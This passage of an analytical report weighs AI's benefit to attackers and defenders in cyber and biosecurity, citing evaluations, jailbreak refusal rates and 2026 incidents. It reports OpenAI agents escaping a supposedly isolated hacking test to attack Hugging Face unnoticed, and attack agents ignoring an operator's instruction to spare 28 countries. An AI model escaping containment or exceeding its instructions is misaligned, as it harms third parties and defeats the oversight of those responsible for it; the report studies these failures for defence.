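Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes, this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

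The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimates that novices with AI are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 novices in 1,000 would succeed without AI, about 87 would succeed with it, though the number could plausibly range from 46 to 155.

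AI seems to have helped people grow human cells. Those with AI succeeded more often (69%, against 55% without it) and about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

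These results apply to novices, who may not notice when a model is wrong. A trained biologist could check the answers and perhaps get more out of the same model. The models are also old. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, and by December 2026 the UK government was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also left out supplier screening, a defence that would matter in a real attack. Participants took their materials from a stocked laboratory, so no supplier had the chance to refuse an order for dangerous genetic material. The uplift of 1.4 therefore belongs in an estimate of gross risk, because the trial didn't test how many people would have got past the suppliers.

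### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

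In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The new version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

Neither range had active defenders. AISI wrote in April that its ranges also lacked defensive tools and that a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. In May it called them "small, undefended enterprise networks" to which the attacker already had access, and in July it said they still had no active defenders or defensive tools. A score on these ranges shows what a model can do once it is inside a weak network that nobody is monitoring.

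AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

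| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route planted for the attacker | Yes | No |
| Automated protection on the computers | No | Yes |
| People or AI responding to alarms | No | No |
| Attacker starts with access to the network | Yes | Yes, partly by mistake |
| Best reported result | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the outer layer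 of the defence went largely untested.

In other respects the range may have been harder than real life. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many working networks. The models also lacked the internet access that attackers normally have, because AISI had tightened its controls. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it did so after agents in an earlier test acted against real people.

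The largest gap is the lack of a security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that found and expelled every intruder within ten hours would have stopped the median run but not the fastest. This is the strategy of delay described earlier. But these times were recorded with no defenders present. An agent that had to avoid setting off alarms might work more slowly, which would give the team more time but fewer clues.

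Haigh said the results were no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both statements fit the evidence, since many companies have no such team.

The result also shows that people can badly misjudge a defence they built. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If specialists can be that wrong about a network they designed to be difficult, a company's opinion of its own network deserves little weight until someone has attacked it.

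AISI tested what the models can do alone and did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker. For a complete beginner the two may be nearly the same, because someone who could never have captured such a network, but who can start an agent and pay $168 for a median run, owes almost all of any success to the model. For an expert the uplift could be mainly in speed and cost, and measuring it would require a comparison group of experts working without AI.

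### Finding and repairing flaws

The largest public experiment on defence in these domains is a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Much critical infrastructure depends on this software. According to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), the rules prohibited human help and rewarded systems for finding flaws, proving that they existed and repairing them correctly.

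For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43. That is 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of those the systems found. The average time to submit a repair was 45 minutes. (DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, so older reports, such as its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 77% found and 61% repaired.)

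In the semifinal a year earlier, AI systems had found only 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%. The systems clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the semifinal used five software projects and the final used 28. The final's totals combine the work of all seven systems, so a company that installed one of them should expect it to find fewer than 86% of the flaws.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be finding a flaw, repairing it, or assessing a report about one, and several teams could succeed at the same task. The cost per repair was much higher. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or roughly $6,600 per repair, counting the 43 planted flaws they repaired and the 11 repairs they offered for real ones. One team working alone might have spent less per repair because it would have avoided the duplication, but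 it would also have repaired fewer flaws.

The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. All 11 repairs were to the Java programs. Finding real flaws is better evidence of usefulness than finding planted ones, but no success rate can be calculated because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained.

The formula from Garfinkel and Dafoe gives an idea of what such tools might do for defenders. Suppose an attacker also finds 54 of the 63 planted flaws. If the attacker's 54 are a random selection and the defender has repaired 43, the attacker can still use about

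54 × (63 − 43) / 63 = 17 flaws.

If the attacker uses the same tools and finds the same 54 vulnerabilities, all 54 are usable until the defender installs the repairs, and 11 remain usable afterwards. The contest measured how quickly a system can write a repair, but not how quickly hospitals and utilities can install it. Haigh now advises organisations to repair vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". Even when a repair takes 45 minutes to write, they can do this only if they also install it quickly.

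Later tests have moved closer to working systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for badly configured settings in a trial copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The test shows that the method can work, but AISI didn't compare it with staff searching for the same two weeks without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science department (DSIT) and the NCSC, argues that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how useful AI is to defenders.

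Detecting an intruder may be harder for AI than repairing a flaw. Simbian, a security vendor, tested frontier models on records of real network activity, and SecurityBrief reports that the models fell well short of acting as defenders on their own. A vendor's test deserves some caution, but the rarity of hostile events is a reason to expect difficulty. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. A model that flags 90% of the hostile events and 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so staff would have to check more than 100 alarms for each true one. A repair is easier to check, because the tester can run the program again and see whether the flaw has gone.

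### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Researchers have tested an attack on this defence using an AI protein-design tool, which can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its function may survive.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software could detect AI-designed variants of known dangerous proteins. The researchers used openly available AI to create more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* describes. Thousands of variants got through, and some of the systems could not detect them reliably. The researchers and the software's developers then wrote and deployed updates. The updated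 systems detected on average 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals, according to the group's *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

This study is much closer to a net assessment than the laboratory trial or the early cyber ranges, because it tests an AI-assisted attack against a defence in commercial use and measures detection before and after the defenders responded. The developers also made good use of the adaptation window by updating their software before the study appeared in *Science*.

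The 97% doesn't measure the share of biological attacks that screening would stop. The researchers used a computer to predict which variants were likely to work, without making them, so some variants that the software missed may be harmless, and some that they set aside as unlikely to work may be dangerous. The figure is also an average over several systems. If three systems detected everything and the fourth detected 88%, the average would be 97%, but an attacker who knew which supplier used the fourth system could order there and face a detection rate of only 88%. The software also provides no protection at suppliers that don't use it.

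Attackers can also respond to the update, and the next design tool may produce variants of a different kind. The study measured only one exchange, in which the attack changed and the defence caught up. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that screening software, which looks for known proteins of concern, will in future have the harder task of predicting whether a newly invented protein is dangerous. The test behind the 97% figure therefore needs repeating as design tools change.

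It would be wrong to multiply the 3% of variants that the software misses by the uplift of 1.4 from the trial by Hong and colleagues. The trial involved novices growing a harmless virus, whereas the 3% comes from specialists redesigning proteins on a computer. The people who could do the redesign are unlikely to be the ones who struggled to assemble DNA. A net estimate would need the same group of attackers to go through both stages.

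### Safeguards on the model itself

For the Zero Energy runs, AISI switched off the model's own refusal to help, a defence that developers do test against attack. OpenAI tried to get GPT-6 Astra to assist with forbidden cyber requests using "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

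The drop from 41% to 8.5% in requests that get through is a large improvement in the safeguard, but the model behind it also became more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy cyber range, so its help was not enough to attack a network of that kind, however often it complied. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run, so the 8.5% of requests that still get through could matter more than the 41% did before. An assessor needs both measures, because refusals alone would suggest that risk is falling and the cyber range alone would suggest that it is rising.

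The 91.5% refusal rate doesn't translate directly into a share of attacks stopped. Capturing a network takes many requests, so hardly any attack would succeed if Astra judged each one independently. But a jailbreak that works once may well work again, which would make the failures far from independent. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how much protection these measures add.

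These protections work only on models that their developers control. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. AISI had warned in July that its measurements of this gap might not predict how soon open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability, so they could take longer to catch up. Once attackers can download a model comparable to Astra, Astra's refusals will not protect against them.

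### Putting defenders into the range

In its April report, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had automated protection but still no real-time response. Mathur reports that the next version will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and have models start from both outside and inside it. That will test the outer layer that the router mistake exposed, but to measure the balance between attack and defence, a range also needs defenders who act during the attack.

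Alias Robotics tested its own automated defender, which closed connections and changed security rules during attacks. Its paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, claims that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%. Because the company develops such software, an independent group should repeat the test. Even so, the wide range suggests that the same kind of defender can stop every attack on one network and fail about half the time on another.

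To turn results like these into the e of the residual-risk formula, a tester needs the attackers' success rate with and without the defence:

e = 1 − (success with the defence / success without it).

If attackers succeeded in every run before the defence was added and in 55% afterwards, e is 45%. If they had succeeded in only 60% before, e would be about 8%. The tester should also record how much the defence disrupts the work of the people it protects, because a defender that disconnected every computer at the first alarm would get a perfect score but make the network unusable.

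Only a count could show whether researchers publish far more tests of attack than of defence, and DARPA's defence contest was larger than many attack tests. AISI's own ranges do show a narrower imbalance. Between April and December 2026, AISI reported results from three of them, and none had anyone responding to the intruder.

Cost may be part of the reason. In the invented table at the start, AI raised attackers' success against an ordinary defence from 10% to 30%. A tester would need about 60 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The net change, from 10% to 12%, would take about 3,800 runs in each group, too many for a trial with human volunteers to be feasible. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, one group of that size would cost more than $600,000, not counting any defenders.

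Testers can learn more from fewer runs by recording how far each attack went and how long the defenders took to notice it. Hong and colleagues learned more from the 22 intermediate steps than from nine completed sequences, and the same approach would suit a defended range. If a new model halves the time it takes to reach the most sensitive machines, and the defenders take as long as before to notice the attack, the balance is moving towards the attacker, even if the defenders still win most runs.

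## What real incidents and deployed defences show

Security teams and incident investigators record things that a test range leaves out, such as how many weeks a company takes to install a security fix or how many hours pass between an alarm and the first response. The records are patchy, and many come from firms that sell security products, but they involve real attackers, and defenders who also had other work to do.

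### Why attackers may gain first

In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a panel of US experts expects AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. This is because one person or agent can do a whole attack task alone, such as searching for a flaw, writing code to exploit it or composing a deceptive message, so a faster tool shortens nearly all of the work. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and install changes without breaking systems that people depend on, and AI speeds up only parts of this.

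Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an attack takes ten days, nine of technical work and one of waiting. A repair takes 40 days, ten of technical work and 30 of testing, approval and waiting for a maintenance slot. A tool that makes technical work ten times faster cuts the attack to 1.9 days but the repair only to 31. The same tool saves the attacker 81% of the time and the defender about 23%. If the defender then halved those 30 days of testing, approval and waiting, the repair would take 16 days, a bigger saving than the tool provided.

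The panel hopes that defenders will gain the advantage in the longer term because, unlike attackers, they have a full view of their own systems. AI could let them continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, which most organisations now do only intermittently. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), panel member Paul England says the main task is to shorten the interval between the attackers' period of advantage and the defenders'. No one on the panel estimates when the advantage will shift.

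This is a forecast by well-informed people, and by design the consultation contains no formal findings or recommendations. The panel says there is no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, or for tracking how that changes. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both sides in *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, using benchmarks, a literature review, their own tests and a survey. They concluded that AI's use in attack was ahead of its use in defence, but their tests used agents from early 2025, which are now several generations old. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% of experts also thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders for now.

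The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, starts from a more favourable view of defence. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) accepts that attackers have always had structural advantages in computer networks, but argues that AI has so far reduced them by letting defenders monitor huge networks and react at machine speed. He names three developments that could reverse this effect.

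The cost of running the best models can favour attackers. Suppose it costs $100 to search one system thoroughly. A company with 10,000 systems pays $1 million to search them all, while an attacker who picks 50 of them pays $5,000. If a search costs one cent, the company pays only $100. Withers points out that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet developers keep charging tens of dollars per million tokens (word fragments) for their newest models. So a defender can cheaply search everything with last year's model, but may still face an attacker who uses this year's on a few valuable targets.

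The other two are full automation and unreliability. Sophisticated attacks used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which Withers thinks helps explain why Russian cyber attacks played only a modest part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automating every stage would remove that limit. Unreliable AI hurts defenders more, because a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same disruption as an attack, while a criminal whose agent fails can usually try again.

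*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that AI will strengthen defence if defenders get trusted access to the best models, sort flaws quickly by importance and have an effective way to repair them. Otherwise, it argues, attackers will find and use flaws faster than defenders can fix them. It notes that the strongest defensive results still come from controlled or pilot settings. It also cites a warning that over 10% of AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities, so AI could add new flaws as defenders repair old ones.

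These three assessments conflict less than they seem to. Withers described AI's effect up to September 2025 and warned that it could change. By June 2026, the National Academies' panel thought it was changing. CSIS allows for either result. It proposes a national record of breaches with consistent definitions and quarterly reports, which would supply some of the repeated measurements now missing.

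### The race between exploit and patch

Several organisations measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, and their results range from less than zero to almost three months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives the average time from the release of the patch. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts the days until a flaw is added to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard cited in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), averages the time from public disclosure to confirmed exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the security firm VulnCheck's records to give the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation.

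| Measure of time to exploitation | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's average, from the patch | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time to reach the US government's list | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock's average, from disclosure | 1 week (2025) | 1 day (2026) |
| Median in Garrity's data, from publication | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

All four have fallen, though their levels are not comparable. The first has fallen far from its 2018 average, which Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives as 63 days. A negative average means that attackers exploited some flaws, but not necessarily all, before a patch existed. If attackers exploit five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 16 days after it, the average is −7, but quick patching would still have protected people against half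 of them.

Garrity's median is so much longer because VulnCheck also counts old flaws, including some that had been public for more than four years when attackers first used them. The median fell from 120 days to 80 because old flaws made up a smaller share of those exploited, according to the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Flaws public for over a year fell from 36% of the total in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026, while the share exploited within a month of becoming public barely changed, from 38% to 39%. So the lower median is poor evidence that attackers have become faster in the first few weeks, when an organisation is most likely to be unprotected.

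The number of quickly exploited flaws had not risen much either. Within 31 days, attackers were using about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 0.8% and 2.2%, a range that includes the 1.4% rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest".

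That was a fair reading of the data to June, but evidence of exploitation often surfaces months after a flaw is published, so the figures for recent flaws will rise. The most striking AI-run campaigns of the year also came after his data ended. The Zero Day Clock errs in the other direction when it projects an average of one minute for 2027, because it extends a steep fall that could have come from a few fast campaigns.

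The evidence on defenders is clearer. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose to 43 days from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's coverage of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the study had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38%. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys supplied over a billion repair records, describes defenders as working harder than ever but still falling behind.

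Organisations seem to be repairing about as many critical flaws as before, but they have more to repair. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before. As a rough illustration, repairing 38% of 100 flaws means 38 repairs, and repairing 26% of 150 means 39. If AI now adds more flaws without increasing the number of repairs, the share repaired will fall again.

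Mandiant's −7 days is an average over flaws that attackers actually used, many of them secretly. Verizon's 43 days is a median over known flaws in thousands of companies, most of which nobody attacked through that particular flaw, so the 50-day difference between the figures does not measure exposure. The figures do show that patching alone cannot protect against the fastest attackers, but they do not show that AI caused the problem. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, and attributes the problem to slow and sometimes incomplete patching.

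### Whether a head start reaches defenders

The time by which open-weight models lag behind the leading models is a guide to the length of the adaptation window. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the general lag at four months in May 2026. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks.

Whether that is enough depends on how long the whole repair takes. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. If the maker uses all 90, and users then take the median 43 days to install the patch, the repair takes 133 days. With a lag of four months (about 122 days), the typical organisation is exposed for 11 days (building time minus adaptation window). With a lag of seven months, it has 80 days to spare. Half of all organisations take longer than the median, though, and some never finish patching.

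The largest test of giving defenders a head start is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'* reports that in about a month some 50 partners and the model found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners clearly had little trouble finding flaws, but of the 23,019 reported findings Garrity counts in all, only 126 had become published entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had used only one of those 126.

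The low ratio of 126 to 23,019 is hard to interpret. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, makers can repair a flaw without giving it a catalogue entry, and the programme is meant to keep a flaw secret until its repair is ready. The more than 150 findings that had passed their disclosure deadline without an update are a better sign of trouble. The Center for Internet Security says that elsewhere, too, reports are arriving faster than people can handle them, and that some programmes for reporting flaws, including the one for the widely used tool cURL, are closing.

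Secrecy is also becoming less reliable. Open-source developers often keep a serious flaw under embargo, telling only a few people until the patch is ready. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose own agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before any public patch existed. If a rumour is enough, every extra partner in an early-access programme makes a leak more likely, and a leak shortens defenders' head start more than it used to.

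Restricting access to a model doesn't prevent attacks that can be carried out without it. The chief executive of the security firm Intruder reports in TechRadar that his researchers used generally available models to build an automated system, which found a serious new flaw in a WordPress plugin. His firm sells protection against such flaws, but this one is officially catalogued and another researcher found it independently. The largest AI-run attack campaign of the summer used flaws that were already public.

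Early access gives software makers time, and they have used it to find many flaws. There is much less evidence that it has helped the schools, clinics and water companies that have to install the repairs. CSIS says these less wealthy users often lack the money, expertise and sense of urgency to do this, and it wants government to pay for some of the work. It is more hopeful about small firms that move their data to large cloud providers, because one provider can install a repair for thousands of customers at once.

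### Detection and response in 2026

Some attackers will get in however fast defenders patch, and the outcome then depends on how soon someone notices and acts. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations spotted the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Yet the median time before anyone noticed an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. Some intruders stayed nearly 400 days. A standard policy is to delete activity logs after 90 days, so the record of how they got in was gone by the time anyone looked.

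Defenders have less time to respond to break-ins than they used to. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another doing the damage. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. Security teams can therefore no longer safely leave a minor alarm for a few hours.

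Mandiant's figures also show attackers adapting to a defence that worked. As automated email filters improved, deceptive emails fell to 6% of break-ins. Attackers turned to the telephone, often posing as staff to a company's help desk, and such calls rose to 11%. An assessor who looked only at email would overstate the filters' benefit, because some of the harm had moved to the telephone. Kutscher still did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributed the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures.

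That judgement was harder to maintain by the autumn. At the end of August 2026, an operator directed several hundred AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that, according to the security firm GreyNoise, preparation began four days after PaperCut's maker published a warning, and the first break-in at a real victim came less than four hours later. GreyNoise eventually identified 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, reports that half of them were schools, that the agents broke into 11 of them within 26 seconds, and that the agents ran on a cheap open-weight model.

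Patching failed here because defenders had four days and the median organisation needs 43. The inner defences may have done better. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of the 395, about 3%, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt. But the attacker may not have tried to go further everywhere, so these figures don't show that inner defences stop 97% of attacks. The share that the outer defences stopped is also unknown, because nobody knows how many organisations the agents attacked without success. The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they attacked targets there anyway, which bears on loss of control.

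The best breakdown of response times comes from an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September, in which AI agents acted on their own inside the network. According to Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later and took another nine hours to contain it.

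The sequence took about 28 hours, and two-thirds of that was the wait between the alarm and the first action. Acting on the alarm at once would have saved 19 hours, compared with 19 minutes for perfect detection. If containment still took nine hours, the attack would have ended in under ten. That difference would matter against a capable agent, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to capture AISI's hardest simulated network was 15.4 hours. One remedy, suggested in Eurasia Review, is to approve emergency restrictions in advance, so that whoever sees the alarm can cut off a machine without finding a manager first. This would take few resources, though some false alarms would interrupt people's work.

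Two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, leaked before a patch was ready. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that a researcher using AI had found them in a week, after they had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. The earliest warning of an attack came from one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers, which recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public. The attempt came before the fix, by only 12 hours according to Ezra and Zhang, though The Costa Rica News dates the official patch to 21 October. O'Brien says the first reported attempts after the flaws became public came within 19 minutes.

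A decoy can help defenders identify which flaw to worry about, but it can't stop an attack by itself. It costs the same no matter how many organisations use the warning, so Bono's case for pooling warnings applies here, provided the warning reaches everyone and they can act on it. No patch was available, so acting meant limiting access to the vulnerable sites or watching them more closely.

The clearest evidence that attackers have automated the whole sequence, from finding flaws to breaking in, came in mid-November. Google's researchers found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that compared software before and after security updates, worked out what each update fixed, and attacked websites that had not installed it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google said it was the first time it had seen attackers use AI to find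 flaws and break in through them "without a human in the loop". The server held data stolen from victims, so some attacks had succeeded, but Google did not show that every attack succeeded or that every stage of each break-in was automatic. One of the developments that Withers thought could reverse AI's benefit to defenders had therefore begun, at least for simple targets, about 14 months after he described it. A few days before Google's finding, the FBI had warned about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that attackers had already used on banks and government departments.

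Software publishers now face a difficult choice about releasing a patch, because it protects users who install it but attackers can study it to learn how to attack everyone else. Automatic updates reduce this problem for phones and laptops. They work less well for hospital scanners and factory controllers, because an untested change can stop the machine.

#### When the attacker was a developer's own agent

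The breach of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, tested different defences because no criminal was involved. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test in what the company believed was an isolated environment. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that they escaped and attacked the library without their handlers' knowledge. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August incident report.

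The first defence, isolation, failed. Monitoring by the developer, OpenAI, should have been the second, but it took nine days from the start of the attack to identify the source. The victim went public within three days of the attack ending, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. This matters when counting defences against loss of control, because a developer is best placed to see what its agents are doing, yet a company with no view of the test raised the alarm first. If the agents had chosen a target with weaker security, such as a school, the attack might have gone unexplained for much longer.

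The delay was longer in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its online portal was accessed without authorisation on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. It is unclear from these dates alone whether the access was detected late or reported late. Better monitoring would address late detection, while a legal deadline would address late reporting. In both cases, the government could not use its capacity to cope with the incident until it learned of it, because the officials responsible for the portal had no reason to check it or to warn anyone whose data it held.

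The simplest success of the year came when a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter an open-source program, rejected malicious code. Rejecting code at that point protects every user of the program, and nobody has to detect an intruder or install a fix afterwards. But this defence depends on the attention of one person, often a volunteer, and AI is increasing the number of changes and reports that maintainers have to read. Even if a tired volunteer rejected nine in ten malicious changes, which would be an excellent record, the tenth would still reach every user.

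Somebody noticed each of these cases and chose to publish it. Attacks that a filter stopped are seldom reported, and attacks that nobody has found yet can't be. The incidents can therefore show how a defence fails and how long the failure lasts, but not how often defences fail.

### Biological defences in service

Biological defences have faced far fewer deliberate attacks, so the evidence on them is mostly about coverage, legal duties and past emergencies. The usual figure for coverage comes from members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who commit to screening both orders and customers. They have long said they hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That figure measures capacity rather than orders, and nobody outside the industry audits it.

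If that figure is right, and the members' software catches 97% of dangerous AI-designed variants (the average Wittmann and colleagues reached after their updates), an order for such a variant sent to a random supplier would have a 78% chance of being detected. But an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so bringing those suppliers into the system would do more than raising the software's detection rate from 97% to 99%.

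The law has done little to close that gap. The 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen, so it didn't bind suppliers that served only private customers. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain's October 2024 guidance was voluntary. A law requiring every supplier in one country to screen would still not cover foreign suppliers, or the benchtop machines that laboratories can use to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

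If prevention fails, vaccines are the slowest layer of defence, though people tend to think of them first. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. That was far faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease, but manufacture and delivery took many more months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the 326 days to 100.

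AI may help design a vaccine, but trials take longer than design. Moderna's candidate was first given to a volunteer in March 2020, about nine weeks after the sequence appeared, and most of the remaining time went on trials. The National Academies' panel describes the same problem in network defence, where a faster tool shortens only the technical share of the work. Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If cases doubled every week unchecked, they would double 14 times before the vaccine was ready, and one case would become about 16,000. Masks, testing and contact tracing have to keep cases down until then, and they can start in the first week only if the equipment and staff are already in place.

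## What expert panels and forecasters estimate

No AI-assisted epidemic is known to have happened, so nobody can count how often the defences against one fail. When such records don't exist, assessors ask experts for estimates. Their estimates of harm are hard to use in a net assessment unless the question specifies which defences to assume, and surveys differ a great deal on this.

### Five threats to Australia

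In August 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks, released a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The survey applied the British government's scoring method to five AI threats. Experts judged how likely each was to cause at least moderate harm (about nine deaths or A$20 million of economic loss) in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be, and whether the Australian government's current measures were adequate. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation, gives the share of experts who chose each answer.

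| Threat | At least 55% likely to cause moderate harm | High impact if it happens | Current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that pursue the right goal badly | 71% | 48% | 78% |
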